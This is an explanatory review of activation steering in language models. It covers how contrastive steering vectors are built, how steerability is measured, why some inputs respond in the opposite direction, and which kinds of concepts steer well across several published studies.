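# Predicting which concepts and behaviors a language model can be steered on

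## How a steering vector is built and how its success is scored

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it generates text. It leaves the prompt and the model's trained parameters unchanged and adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the values the model computes internally as it produces each new word. A suitable vector can make a chat model more sycophantic, for example, or more likely to refuse. The method takes little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

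Steering is also uneven. The same method shifts some behaviors strongly and others hardly at all, and on some inputs it shifts the model's behavior in the opposite direction from the one intended. Testing this directly requires generating and grading a lot of text, so researchers have looked for measurements of the model's internals that could predict the outcome. How good such a prediction is depends on how success is defined, and researchers measure it in several ways that do not always agree.

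### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and the tokens before it, then adds the update to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the Meta model used in much of the early steering research, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

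Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode human-recognizable features, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as directions in the space of activations. Moving an activation further along the sentiment direction would then make the represented sentiment more positive. The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are. The weak version is supported by simple linear classifiers, which repeatedly find single directions that track sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and by the fact that pushing activations along such directions changes behavior accordingly. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for current architectures. Experiments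 on recurrent networks and small language models found "onion-like" axes, on which a greater distance from the center represents a different class of thing rather than more of the same thing.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) cautions that most of the favorable evidence comes from inputs similar to those used to find the direction. Nearly any smooth function looks linear over a small enough region, but a steering vector that has to work across many prompts needs the direction to hold globally. The weak hypothesis therefore supports steering in general but doesn't guarantee that a particular behavior can be steered.

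### Building a vector from the "10 dollars now" question

Panickssery and colleagues introduced Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which finds a direction by subtraction. Braun illustrates it with a question from a dataset about short-sighted preferences. The question offers the model a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. The behavior to steer toward is taking the smaller, earlier reward, so B is the positive answer.

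The experimenter writes the question twice, ending one copy with "Answer: (B" and the other with "Answer: (A". The two copies form a contrastive pair, which is a pair of inputs that differ in whether they show the target behavior. The experimenter runs the model on each copy separately and stores the layer 13 activation at the position of the letter. Subtracting the A copy's activation from the B copy's gives one difference vector.

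A single difference vector carries a good deal besides short-sightedness, most obviously the difference between the letter B and the letter A. The remedy is to average over many questions, and Tan and colleagues randomize which letter carries the behavior so that the letters cancel. With $N$ questions $x_i$, positive answers $y_i^+$, negative answers $y_i^-$, and $a(\cdot)$ for the stored activation, the steering vector is

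$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right].$$

Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of 4,096 and three pairs gave the differences (3, 1), (2, −2) and (1, 1). Their mean is (2, 0). The first coordinate, on which the pairs agree, survives, and the second cancels. Braun uses 250 pairs per behavior. For most of 36 behaviors, a vector from only 100 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

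The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so the CAA vector runs from the center of the negative activations to the center of the positive ones. It does not depend on which positive was paired with which negative, and only the individual difference vectors retain that information. Unlike indices such as d' and SNR, the CAA vector also does not reflect the spread of the two groups around their centers.

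To steer the model, the experimenter replaces the activation $a$ at the chosen layer with $a + \lambda s$, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. A strength of 1 moves the average negative activation to the average positive one, and a negative strength steers away from the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. They chose the layer by testing every layer with strengths of −1 and 1. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the effect was strongest around layer 13, and many later studies used that layer too.

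At a given strength, CAA adds the same vector regardless of how much of the behavior the model already shows in that context. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), count this among CAA's main limitations, because the strength alone does not determine how the steered model will act.

Researchers who work with free text build the pairs differently. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write five pairs of opposed instructions for each concept, then combine each pair with 100 questions. The model being steered answers each question under both instructions. The researchers average its activations over the tokens of each answer and subtract one average from the other, which gives 500 difference vectors per layer. The steering vector is again the mean of these vectors.

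### Scoring multiple-choice answers

For testing, the experimenter takes questions that weren't used to build the vector and ends each one at "Answer: (", so the next token has to be the letter. Propensity is the logit of the answer showing the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. If the model gives B a logit of 4 and A a logit of 6 on the dollar question, its propensity for short-sightedness is −2. The effect size on that question is the propensity with steering minus the propensity without it.

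Tan and colleagues prefer logits to probabilities because the logit difference should change more nearly in proportion to a change in the activations, whereas the softmax makes the relation less linear. Both measures rank answers in the same order. They acknowledge that free text is the setting of real interest, but they use multiple choice because free text is hard to score objectively. To connect the two, they cite an observation from the earlier CAA work that when a reply begins with an answer letter, the rest of it usually fits that answer.

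To sum up a whole behavior, they average the propensity over all test questions at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is steerability in the narrow sense. Because the strengths lie symmetrically around zero, the least-squares formula reduces to

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\lambda} \lambda\,\bar m(\lambda),$$

where $\bar m(\lambda)$ is the mean propensity at strength $\lambda$ and the 7 is the sum of the squared strengths. Two consequences follow. The outermost strengths weigh three times as much as the innermost. And suppression earns as much credit as promotion: a vector that lowers the mean propensity by one logit per unit of negative strength, and does nothing at all at positive strengths, still has a slope of 0.5.

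Neither the slope nor the mean effect shows how many inputs moved in the intended direction. An input is anti-steerable if steering lowers the propensity it was meant to raise. Here is an invented case with six test questions at strength 1.

| Question | Propensity without steering | Propensity with steering | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 1.5 | +3.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2.0 |
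| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Mean | 0.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |

The mean effect is +1.0, but steering moved two of the six questions in the wrong direction. Counting answers would make steering look more successful. The model picks the behavior whenever the propensity is above zero, so it does so on three questions before steering and on five after, and no answer flips in the wrong direction. The two failures are visible only when the logits are compared question by question. A failure rate of one third is realistic. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of all samples across 36 behaviors were anti-steerable, although the mean effect was positive.

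### Scoring free text

When the model writes whole replies, there are no two logits to subtract, so researchers have a second language model judge them. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 10 how much each reply displayed the behavior. They also noticed that large steering strengths made the text worse, so they limited the range of strengths. A rating of the behavior alone would not penalize worse text, so a model that answers every question with a string of jokes and no content may score very high on humor.

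Later studies therefore grade both how well a reply expresses the concept and how coherent it is. The judge that Robertson and colleagues use scores each reply from 0 to 100 on both. A coherence score of 0 means the text is not valid English, and 50 means it is a confused ramble. Factual correctness does not count toward coherence. The utility of a setting is the average of the two scores over 100 questions.

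Averaging the concept and coherence scores gives a perfectly coherent reply that ignores the concept (0 + 100)/2 = 50, so the useful part of the scale begins around the middle. The rule for combining the scores can also change which setting ranks highest. For example, if one setting has a concept score of 95 and a coherence score of 45, and another has 60 and 75, the average favors the first, 70 to 67.5. Multiplying the scores and dividing by 100, as Robertson and colleagues do in one of their checks, favors the second, 45 to about 43. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) picks the setting with the highest trait score among those whose average coherence is at least 75, which would exclude the first setting.

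Some judge models also score more strictly than others. When Robertson and colleagues gave the same replies to three judge models, the mean concept scores were 59, 48 and 40. The judges' scores were much more consistent on which settings steered more strongly, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.94. Comparing concepts within one study is therefore more reliable than comparing absolute scores across studies.

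An absolute score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports an average trait score of 51.4 for steering a model to imitate public figures, but a prompt alone got Llama 3.1 8B to 88.7.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a single verdict instead of two scores. A judge labels each reply as under-steered (a sensible answer without the concept), successful, or over-steered (the answer has broken down). For example, if the concept is "response contains emojis" and the prompt asks what machine learning is, a plain definition is under-steered, a definition with an emoji is successful, and a row of emojis with no definition is over-steered. Empty replies and gibberish also count as over-steered. The paper excludes combinations of prompt and concept where the model shows the concept without steering,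 since steering deserves no credit there. Human annotators checked 600 replies, and their chance-corrected agreement with the judge was 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

With these labels, the share of successes first rises with steering strength and then falls as broken replies become more common. A straight-line slope doesn't capture this rise and fall, so free-text studies tend to report the peak. The peak can be the success rate at the single best strength for a concept across all prompts, or the rate when the best strength is chosen separately for each prompt. Fan and colleagues compute both. The per-prompt rate can never be lower, and it is generous because a prompt counts as a success if it succeeds at any of the strengths tried, of which there are 45 for CAA-style vectors.

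### What a forecast has to predict

Studies that try to predict steering success usually compute a measurement for each behavior, score how well the behavior can be steered, and correlate the two. Pearson's correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation, ρ, is the same calculation on ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the measurement puts the behaviors in the same order as their steering scores, even if the relation is curved. Either correlation can be high even when every behavior steers badly, because both measure only how the behaviors compare with one another.

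The choice of steering score to correlate with the predictor matters more. This score may be the mean effect at a fixed layer and strength, the consistency of the effect across inputs, or the best result at any layer and strength. Three invented behaviors show how much these scores can differ.

| Behavior | Mean effect at the default setting | Anti-steerable inputs | Best judge score after a search |
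|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2.0 | 33% | 70 |
| Q | +0.8 | 2% | 62 |
| R | +0.3 | 20% | 88 |

P has the largest mean effect because steering shifts a few inputs a lot. Q shifts nearly every input a little. R seems almost unsteerable at the default setting but ranks first when the right layer is used. Each behavior ranks first in a different column, so a measurement that ranked them perfectly for one column would misrank them for the other two.

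Which column matters depends on the use. P is good enough for someone who wants to shift the average tone of a million replies, but Q is better for a safety behavior that has to hold on each input. Robertson and colleagues argue that much of the literature has confused the first column with the last. A poor score at a fixed layer and strength may come from a hard concept or from a bad setting, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Their target, the best utility found in a search over layers and strengths, avoids that confusion. However, it depends on how long the search runs, and it will be slightly inflated because it is the highest of up to 50 trials on the same 100 questions.

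Papers use "steerability" to mean different things. Tan and colleagues mean the slope, Braun and colleagues mean effect size and reliability together, and Robertson and colleagues mean judged utility. Two papers can therefore report the same numbers but reach different conclusions about whether a measurement predicts steerability.

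## How much steering success varies across inputs, behaviors, prompts and models

Early demonstrations of steering mostly reported average effects on the same kind of prompt used to produce the vector. Tan and colleagues tested how often the average effect holds for individual inputs, and whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. Their results were mixed, and researchers designed several later forecasting studies to explain them.

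### Forty datasets, one slope per question

Most of the 40 datasets come from Model-Written Evaluations, which contains 1,000 questions written by a language model on each of more than 100 traits. These include religious and political views, personality traits such as narcissism, and tendencies that matter for AI safety, such as wanting to avoid being shut down. In a typical item, the model reads a statement, such as one about working unobserved, and answers whether it would say it. "Yes" and "No" are randomly assigned to options A and B. The researchers used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing.

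They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Alibaba's Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21. These layers had worked best for many datasets in a sweep over all layers. To check whether some datasets steered badly only because a different layer suited them better, they repeated the sweep on the worst performers. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Changing the range of steering strengths also made little difference to the overall trends.

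The new step was to fit the line of propensity against steering strength separately for each test question. A dataset's slope equals the average of its questions' slopes. On a dataset about accepting a change to a neutral goal, most slopes lay in one wide cluster around a high median. On the dataset about short-sighted rewards, they fell into two clusters, both some distance from the median. In some datasets with two clusters, all the slopes in one cluster were negative.

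In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector lowered the model's propensity for the behavior. A vector unrelated to the behavior would do this on about half of the inputs by chance. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviors may barely steer because the datasets are too small or too poor, because the model doesn't represent the behavior as a direction, or because the model represents what people regard as one behavior as several separate ones. They did not test these explanations against each other.

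Braun and colleagues repeated the measurement on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets of the same kind. The share of anti-steerable inputs ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They count an input as anti-steerable if steering at a strength of 1 lowers its propensity, while Tan and colleagues use the sign of the slope over seven strengths. The two studies agree closely despite this slight difference. Both used the same model, so the second study confirms the measurement but doesn't show whether it holds for other models.

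*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) describes about a quarter of prompts as anti-steerable on some of the same behaviors, but there the word means that the logits hardly move at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 moved nearly all of them, but the replies often became incoherent or went off topic. More strength can help only with inputs that don't respond, not with those that respond backwards.

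### Steerability bias

To find out why so many inputs moved the wrong way, Tan and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the answer matching the behavior was A or B, and whether it was "Yes" or "No". On many datasets, steering worked much better toward one letter than the other, or toward one word than the other, usually "Yes". They call this steerability bias. The easier letter varied by dataset. It was B for the dataset on accepting a neutral goal and A for the one on the model's awareness of being a language model.

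In an invented example of such a bias, each unit of steering strength raises the behavior's answer by 1 logit relative to the other answer and also raises B by 1.5 logits relative to A. The slope is then 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 on questions where B shows the behavior and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 on questions where A does. If each letter shows the behavior on half of the questions, the average slope is still positive, at 1.0, but the questions form two clusters and half of them are anti-steerable.

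Language models are already known to favor certain letters or positions in multiple-choice tests, and the standard remedy is to recalibrate: measure the preference and subtract it. This does not help here. Say the unsteered model favors A by 2 logits. Recalibration subtracts 2 from the propensity on every question where A shows the behavior and adds 2 where B does. It makes the same correction at every steering strength, so each line moves up or down as a whole and the slopes remain 2.5 and −0.5. Recalibration corrects what the model prefers before steering, whereas steerability bias concerns how far steering moves it. (A correction refitted at each strength would remove the drift in this toy case, but free text has no answer letters to correct.)

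Evenly splitting the letters and the "Yes" and "No" answers in the data used to build the vectors did not remove the bias either. One possible reason is that an even split cancels the letter from the average only if the difference in activations between A and B is the same whichever letter shows the behavior. Another is that even a vector with no letter component could have different effects in later layers depending on which option it has to promote. The study does not establish which of these happens.

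Letters and "Yes"/"No" explain much of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but on others most of it is unexplained, so there may be other biases that nobody has thought to label.

Steering success on an input may depend on which answer the model already favored. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) built vectors from the difference between activations on correct and wrong answers to questions about social bias and safety. It then added the same vector to Gemma-3-4B on questions where the unsteered model found the correct answer likelier and on questions where it found the wrong answer likelier. In both groups, steering raised the likelihood of the already favored answer more. On this account, the vector mostly strengthens whatever the model was inclined to say.

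That could explain anti-steerable inputs. Yu and colleagues also found that a vector built from questions where the model prefers the wrong answer points nearly opposite to one built from questions where it prefers the right one. If this carries over to CAA on behavior datasets, a vector's direction should depend on the model's usual preference in the training questions, and steering should fail on the minority of inputs where that preference is reversed. Datasets on which the unsteered model is evenly split should then be the worst, with close to half of their inputs anti-steerable. This is easy to check because the slope measurement already includes a run at strength zero. For now it is a promising guess, since the steering evidence comes from one small model and two sets of questions.

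*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) found steering vectors that separate positive from negative texts very well but reduce the behavior on average when added. The vectors were added to single attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions, and the effect appeared in three models and across five concepts. Flipping the sign of such a vector fixes the problem, but it doesn't help when only a minority of inputs in a dataset are anti-steerable, because it would also reverse the effect on the majority.

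### Vectors under changed prompts

Developers rarely use a steering vector on exactly the kind of prompt that produced it. Tan and colleagues imitated this mismatch by adding one sentence to each prompt, either before the user's question or in the system message, the standing instruction that precedes a chat. For the trait of believing that no humans are watching, the added sentence told the model that it believed this or that it believed the opposite.

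The researchers ran four tests. In two, they built a vector on plain prompts and applied it where the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behavior. In the other two, which were harder, the system message pushed one way while they built the vector, and the user's message pushed the other way when they applied it. They rescaled the vectors to a common length so that none would look better just for being longer.

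Behaviors that steered well on familiar prompts tended to steer well on changed ones. The Spearman correlation between the slopes on the two kinds of prompt was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average on the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen, though the effect rose or fell far more for some behaviors than for others. The spread between inputs on familiar prompts was a weaker predictor of the spread on changed ones, with correlations of 0.535 for Llama and 0.341 for Qwen. Testing on familiar prompts is therefore a decent way to predict which behaviors will still respond to steering under a new prompt, but a poorer way to predict how consistently they will respond across inputs.

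Tan and colleagues also looked for what makes a vector transfer badly. They divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector built directly in the new setting. If those slopes are 0.6 and 0.8, the ratio is 0.75, so a quarter of the available effect is lost. They left out cases where the slope they were dividing by was below 0.25, because dividing by a small number gives mostly noise.

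The ratio tended to fall as the gap in the unsteered model's propensity between the two settings grew. The correlation was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, so the gap accounts for only about 7% and 21% of the variation in transfer. The cosine similarity between the two settings' vectors also fell as the gap grew, with much stronger correlations of −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. Apparently two vectors can point in noticeably different directions and still have similar effects.

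Tan and colleagues regard even the weak relation as a problem, because people steer models to get behavior the models don't normally show. The worry is justified when a developer builds a vector under a neutral prompt and then uses it under a prompt that pushes the model toward different behavior. It matters less if the developer can rebuild the vector under the prompt the product will use.

### Is steerability a property of the dataset?

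The study's most influential result is that the datasets ranked similarly by steerability in Llama and Qwen, even though the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. The Spearman correlation between the models' slopes was 0.769 on familiar prompts and 0.586 on changed ones. An appendix adds Gemma-2-2B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and reports high correlations for every pair. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

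The two models' average steering effects across datasets correlated at about 0.77 on familiar prompts and 0.59 on changed ones. If each model's score on a dataset is the sum of a part shared by both models and a part specific to that model, and each part varies equally in both, these correlations equal the share of variation that comes from the dataset. With only 40 datasets, the first figure is uncertain, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.87. The shared part is smaller for reliability than for average effect, since the spread between inputs correlated at only 0.465 between the models on familiar prompts and 0.491 on changed ones.

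The study has only one dataset for each behavior, so each result reflects both the behavior and the particular questions used to test it. If those questions are vague or repetitive, or happen to make "Yes" the natural reply, the same flaw affects every model, and their results will agree for that reason. The invented slopes below show how this could happen.

| Dataset | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
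| Short-sightedness, first wording | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Short-sightedness, second wording | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sycophancy, first wording | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sycophancy, second wording | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two models rank the four datasets identically, but wording changes the average slope by 0.8, while behavior changes it by only 0.2. Someone who had only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that short-sightedness steers well and sycophancy doesn't. A second, independently written set of questions for each behavior would expose this mistake, but adding more models would not.

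Some indirect evidence suggests that wording matters this much. The clearest example is steerability bias, since whether the behavior's answer is "Yes" or "No" depends on how the question is written and is unrelated to the trait. Braun and colleagues varied the training prompts in seven ways and found that the same datasets steered well each time, but they kept the format of the test questions fixed. Their result makes the training prompts a less likely explanation for why some datasets steer better than others, which leaves the behavior and the test questions as the main candidates.

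For the short-sightedness questions, *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* reports the highest directional accuracy, 75.6%, for a vector built from a different dataset, about the model's willingness to accept a more harmful goal. That vector was almost perpendicular to the one built for short-sightedness, with a cosine similarity of −0.09. The best of many candidates will score well partly by luck, but the result may also mean that steering on these tests partly affects something the questions share, such as their format.

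The closest thing to a controlled test is in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), which used factual completions instead of personality traits. Billa scored each concept by how often the model's output layer, applied to activations partway through the network, already gives the right next word. Across tasks that differed in prompt format and number of possible answers, this score's correlation with steering success was only 0.18, which is not distinguishable from zero. He then wrote 25 concept sets with two answers each, consistent templates and about 22 items per answer. Across 24 of these, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Differences in format had apparently hidden the differences between concepts. The Model-Written Evaluations are more uniform than Billa's first tasks, so format probably distorts their results less, but nobody has measured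 this.

### Results from more models

Billa's results also support the idea that concepts keep their order of steerability from one model to the next. His score computed on Gemma-2-2B correlated with steering success at 0.85 on Qwen-7B and 0.88 on Llama-8B, predicting it nearly as well as a score computed on the target model itself. The models agree partly because a concept that scores zero in one tends to score zero in the next and can't be steered in either.

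A rank correlation compares only the order of concepts across models, so models with a high correlation can still differ in how well they respond to steering overall. In the Pythia family, Billa counted 5 steerable concepts out of 23 at 160 million parameters and 9 at 6.9 billion, and the average effect more than tripled.

A model's training history may also affect how well it can be steered. *Genesis Steering* (2026) ranks examples for a refusal vector by how likely they are to have been in the model's training data. On Tülu-3-8B, vectors built from the top-ranked examples steered better than vectors built from random subsets of the same size. If this holds generally, the same dataset could produce a good vector for one model and a mediocre one for another. The evidence so far covers only refusal, and nearly all of the vectors steered it well.

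*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) applies the slope measure to six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. It looks for predictors within each model and does not compare rankings across models, so it does not test the 0.769 figure. It does qualify the dataset explanation, because it shows that a dataset's steerability also depends on the layer. With each dataset's average steerability removed, the remaining differences between layers of the same model were still large enough to predict from the activations, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.78.

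The widest survey of models, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), reports the least reassuring results. It covers up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The paper mainly tests function vectors and task vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a task, such as giving antonyms or translating a word, without any examples in the prompt. It does not test CAA. Each result is compared with the same model's accuracy when given five examples.

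With default settings, function vectors recovered at least half of that accuracy in 47% of the combinations of model and task, and at least 90% of it in 20%. Searching over further settings, including strength, raised these shares to 76% and 52%. Task vectors recovered at least half of the accuracy in 69% of combinations and at least 90% in 35%. Function vectors did poorly on translation from English in many models, but Da Silva and colleagues otherwise saw almost no pattern in where function vectors worked. They found nothing in the models' architectures, from the number of layers to the type of attention, that explained the differences. A third method, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of different layers instead of adding a vector. It clearly helped the first Llama model, for which its inventors had reported results, but did little for most of the others.

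This is hard to reconcile with the view that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, unless the methods differ in that respect, which they may well do. Function and task vectors have to supply a whole task, whereas CAA on a multiple-choice question only has to shift the model's preference between two answers already in the prompt. Tan and colleagues also compared only instruction-tuned models, while Da Silva and colleagues included many without instruction tuning. Until someone runs CAA on a similarly wide range of models, with more than one set of questions per behavior, it is safer to assume that tests on a model that takes little compute to run can help decide which behaviors to try first. Those behaviors still have to be tested on the target model to find out whether any of them steer well enough.

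## Which kinds of behavior respond to steering

The easiest way to decide whether a steering vector is worth building would be to read a description of the behavior, without running the model. This would work if, for example, personality traits usually steered well and formatting usually didn't. Two studies sorted large collections of behaviors into categories to look for such a rule. Both found big differences between categories, but their results differ on which categories are hard to steer.

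### The ASTEER dataset

Fan and colleagues steered three small chat models toward 150 concepts on the same 50 instructions. For each concept, they made two vectors from 50 texts that show it and 50 that don't. One is the mean difference between the two sets, and the other is the weights of a linear classifier, or probe, trained to tell them apart. They tried 45 strengths for the first vector and 18 for the second, which produced a dataset of about 1.4 million replies, called ASTEER. They built it mainly to train SteerBoost, which predicts the outcome of steering from the first generated tokens, but it can also be used to compare kinds of concept.

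The concepts are divided into three levels, with 50 in each. Low-level concepts concern the surface of the text, such as emojis or uppercase. Mid-level concepts concern how the reply answers, for example with sarcasm or a clarifying question. High-level concepts are personas, topics and overall framings, such as replying as a lawyer or mentioning physics. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed the concept and still answered the question.

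| Model | Vector | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mean difference | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mean difference | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mean difference | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

Low-level concepts did worst in every row, succeeding roughly half as often as mid-level ones or slightly less. The six rows share their concepts and prompts, so they are not independent tests, but the gap clearly doesn't depend on one model or one way of building the vector. Fan and colleagues conclude that linear vectors capture surface features less well than abstract, semantically richer ones.

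That may be right, but the numbers could have other explanations. The rates appear to average over every strength tried, including some far too weak or too strong. A concept that works on 80% of prompts at 6 of the 45 strengths would get a rate of 10.7%, and one that works on 40% of prompts at 27 strengths would get 24%, if neither works at any other strength. Anyone who plans to tune the strength would prefer the first. Fan and colleagues found that the range of workable strengths was much wider for some concepts than for others, so a low rate could partly reflect a narrow range.

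The levels also differ in how strict their targets are. The low-level list includes "exactly 3 bullet points" and "exactly 4 sentences", while the high-level "mentions music" can be met with a single word. Fan and colleagues included some targets they expected to be nearly impossible, and they give the three bullet points as an example. The boundary between levels looks arbitrary in places, since using "because" at least twice is low-level but using "we" or "our" at least twice is mid-level. ASTEER shows that its low-level concepts are harder to steer, but not whether this is because they concern the surface of the text or because many of them require something exact.

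### Can steering supply knowledge?

The other study, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), proposes a rule that applies directly to descriptions. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors in five categories. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts to bring it out and five to bring out the opposite or something neutral, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 15. They tried steering strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score each reply on the trait, coherence and relevance, each from 0 to 100.

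The average trait score was 90.8 for personality traits such as extraversion and 71.3 for misalignment behaviors such as sycophancy and deception. It fell to 67.1 for persona archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, and to 51.4 for public figures such as Marie Curie. (The fifth category, style and format, comes up below.)

Bas and Novak explain the order by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A disposition affects how the model writes on any topic, so adding the same vector at every word can strengthen it. Imitating Marie Curie convincingly also requires particular facts, such as the discovery of radium, and they argue that a "Marie Curie vector" does not retrieve those facts unless the context already contains them. Llama imitates public figures well when prompted to, so it has learned facts about Curie, but they claim that adding a vector is a poor way to retrieve them.

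Some of their own results don't fit this well. Persona archetypes and style cues score highest when each category is measured by its peak trait score across steering strengths, while personality traits and misalignment behaviors peak lower. Only public figures rank last on both measures. Psychopathy is as much a disposition as narcissism or sycophancy, yet steering produced it less well than a prompt did.

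A larger experiment on the same model suggests that the order of the categories depends heavily on how the vector is built. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts in five classes. For example, to get a vector for fear of marriage, they compared prompts with and without an opening instruction to personify someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt ends in the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. With the data and algorithm fixed, they varied which token's activation they used. The table shows the percentage of concepts they steered successfully, rounded to whole numbers. Topophiles are people who love a particular place, and experts are specialists in an academic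 field.

| Class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Best guess per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moods | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Fears | 75 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 73 |
| Experts | 36 | 14 | 55 | 34 | 79 |
| Personas | 46 | 25 | 63 | 33 | 63 |
| Topophiles | 77 | 7 | 20 | 23 | 78 |

With vectors taken from the closing marker, moods steer almost perfectly and fears hardly ever, although both are dispositions. Experts, which should require knowledge, steer five times as well as fears. With vectors from the opening marker, fears steer better than experts. The last column uses, at each layer, whichever of the four tokens attends most to the added instruction. Combined with changes to the training labels and the choice of layers, this method steered about 95% of all 512 concepts. A researcher who used only the closing marker could wrongly conclude that fears resist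 steering. These vectors come from a nonlinear learning algorithm, but Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the token with mean differences.

Steering can also bring out a great deal of knowledge. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, steered models toward human languages, programming languages and science subjects by adding a vector at every layer. The model already has the vocabulary and grammar to write in another language, so the vector only has to make the model use them. Beaglehole and colleagues also report that earlier contrastive methods failed on some of these targets, so a developer using plain CAA might have concluded that such targets can't be steered.

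Personality traits are not always easy to steer. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, derived vectors for the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness) from the answers Llama 3.3 70B gave while playing 406 fictional characters. When the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, the extraversion vector shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted. Steering changed its open-ended replies very little. A character description in the prompt cancelled the effect even when the model chose from the list.

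This is far from the 90.8 that Bas and Novak report, and steering strength may explain much of the difference. Frising and Balcells kept to strengths at which the text stayed coherent and added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. Bas and Novak's steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance across all categories, but their trait score does not include either measure. The studies also differ in model size and in how they graded free text. Frising and Balcells graded it by reading examples.

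The knowledge rule is therefore wrong in its strong form, which says that steering works for dispositions and fails wherever a behavior needs knowledge. A narrower version may hold, in which a single vector can make the model draw on a broad body of knowledge, such as French or chemistry, but is bad at making the model produce the particular facts that make an imitation convincing. The consistently low scores for public figures fit this narrower version. Grading the Curie replies separately for manner and for biographical content would test it, because a single trait score mixes the two.

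### The disagreement about formatting

The two studies conflict most directly on formatting. Surface features are the hardest group to steer in ASTEER, while Bas and Novak found that style and format cues reached some of the highest peak scores of any category. They also found large differences within the category. Double spacing steered well, but capital letters often did worse under steering than under a prompt.

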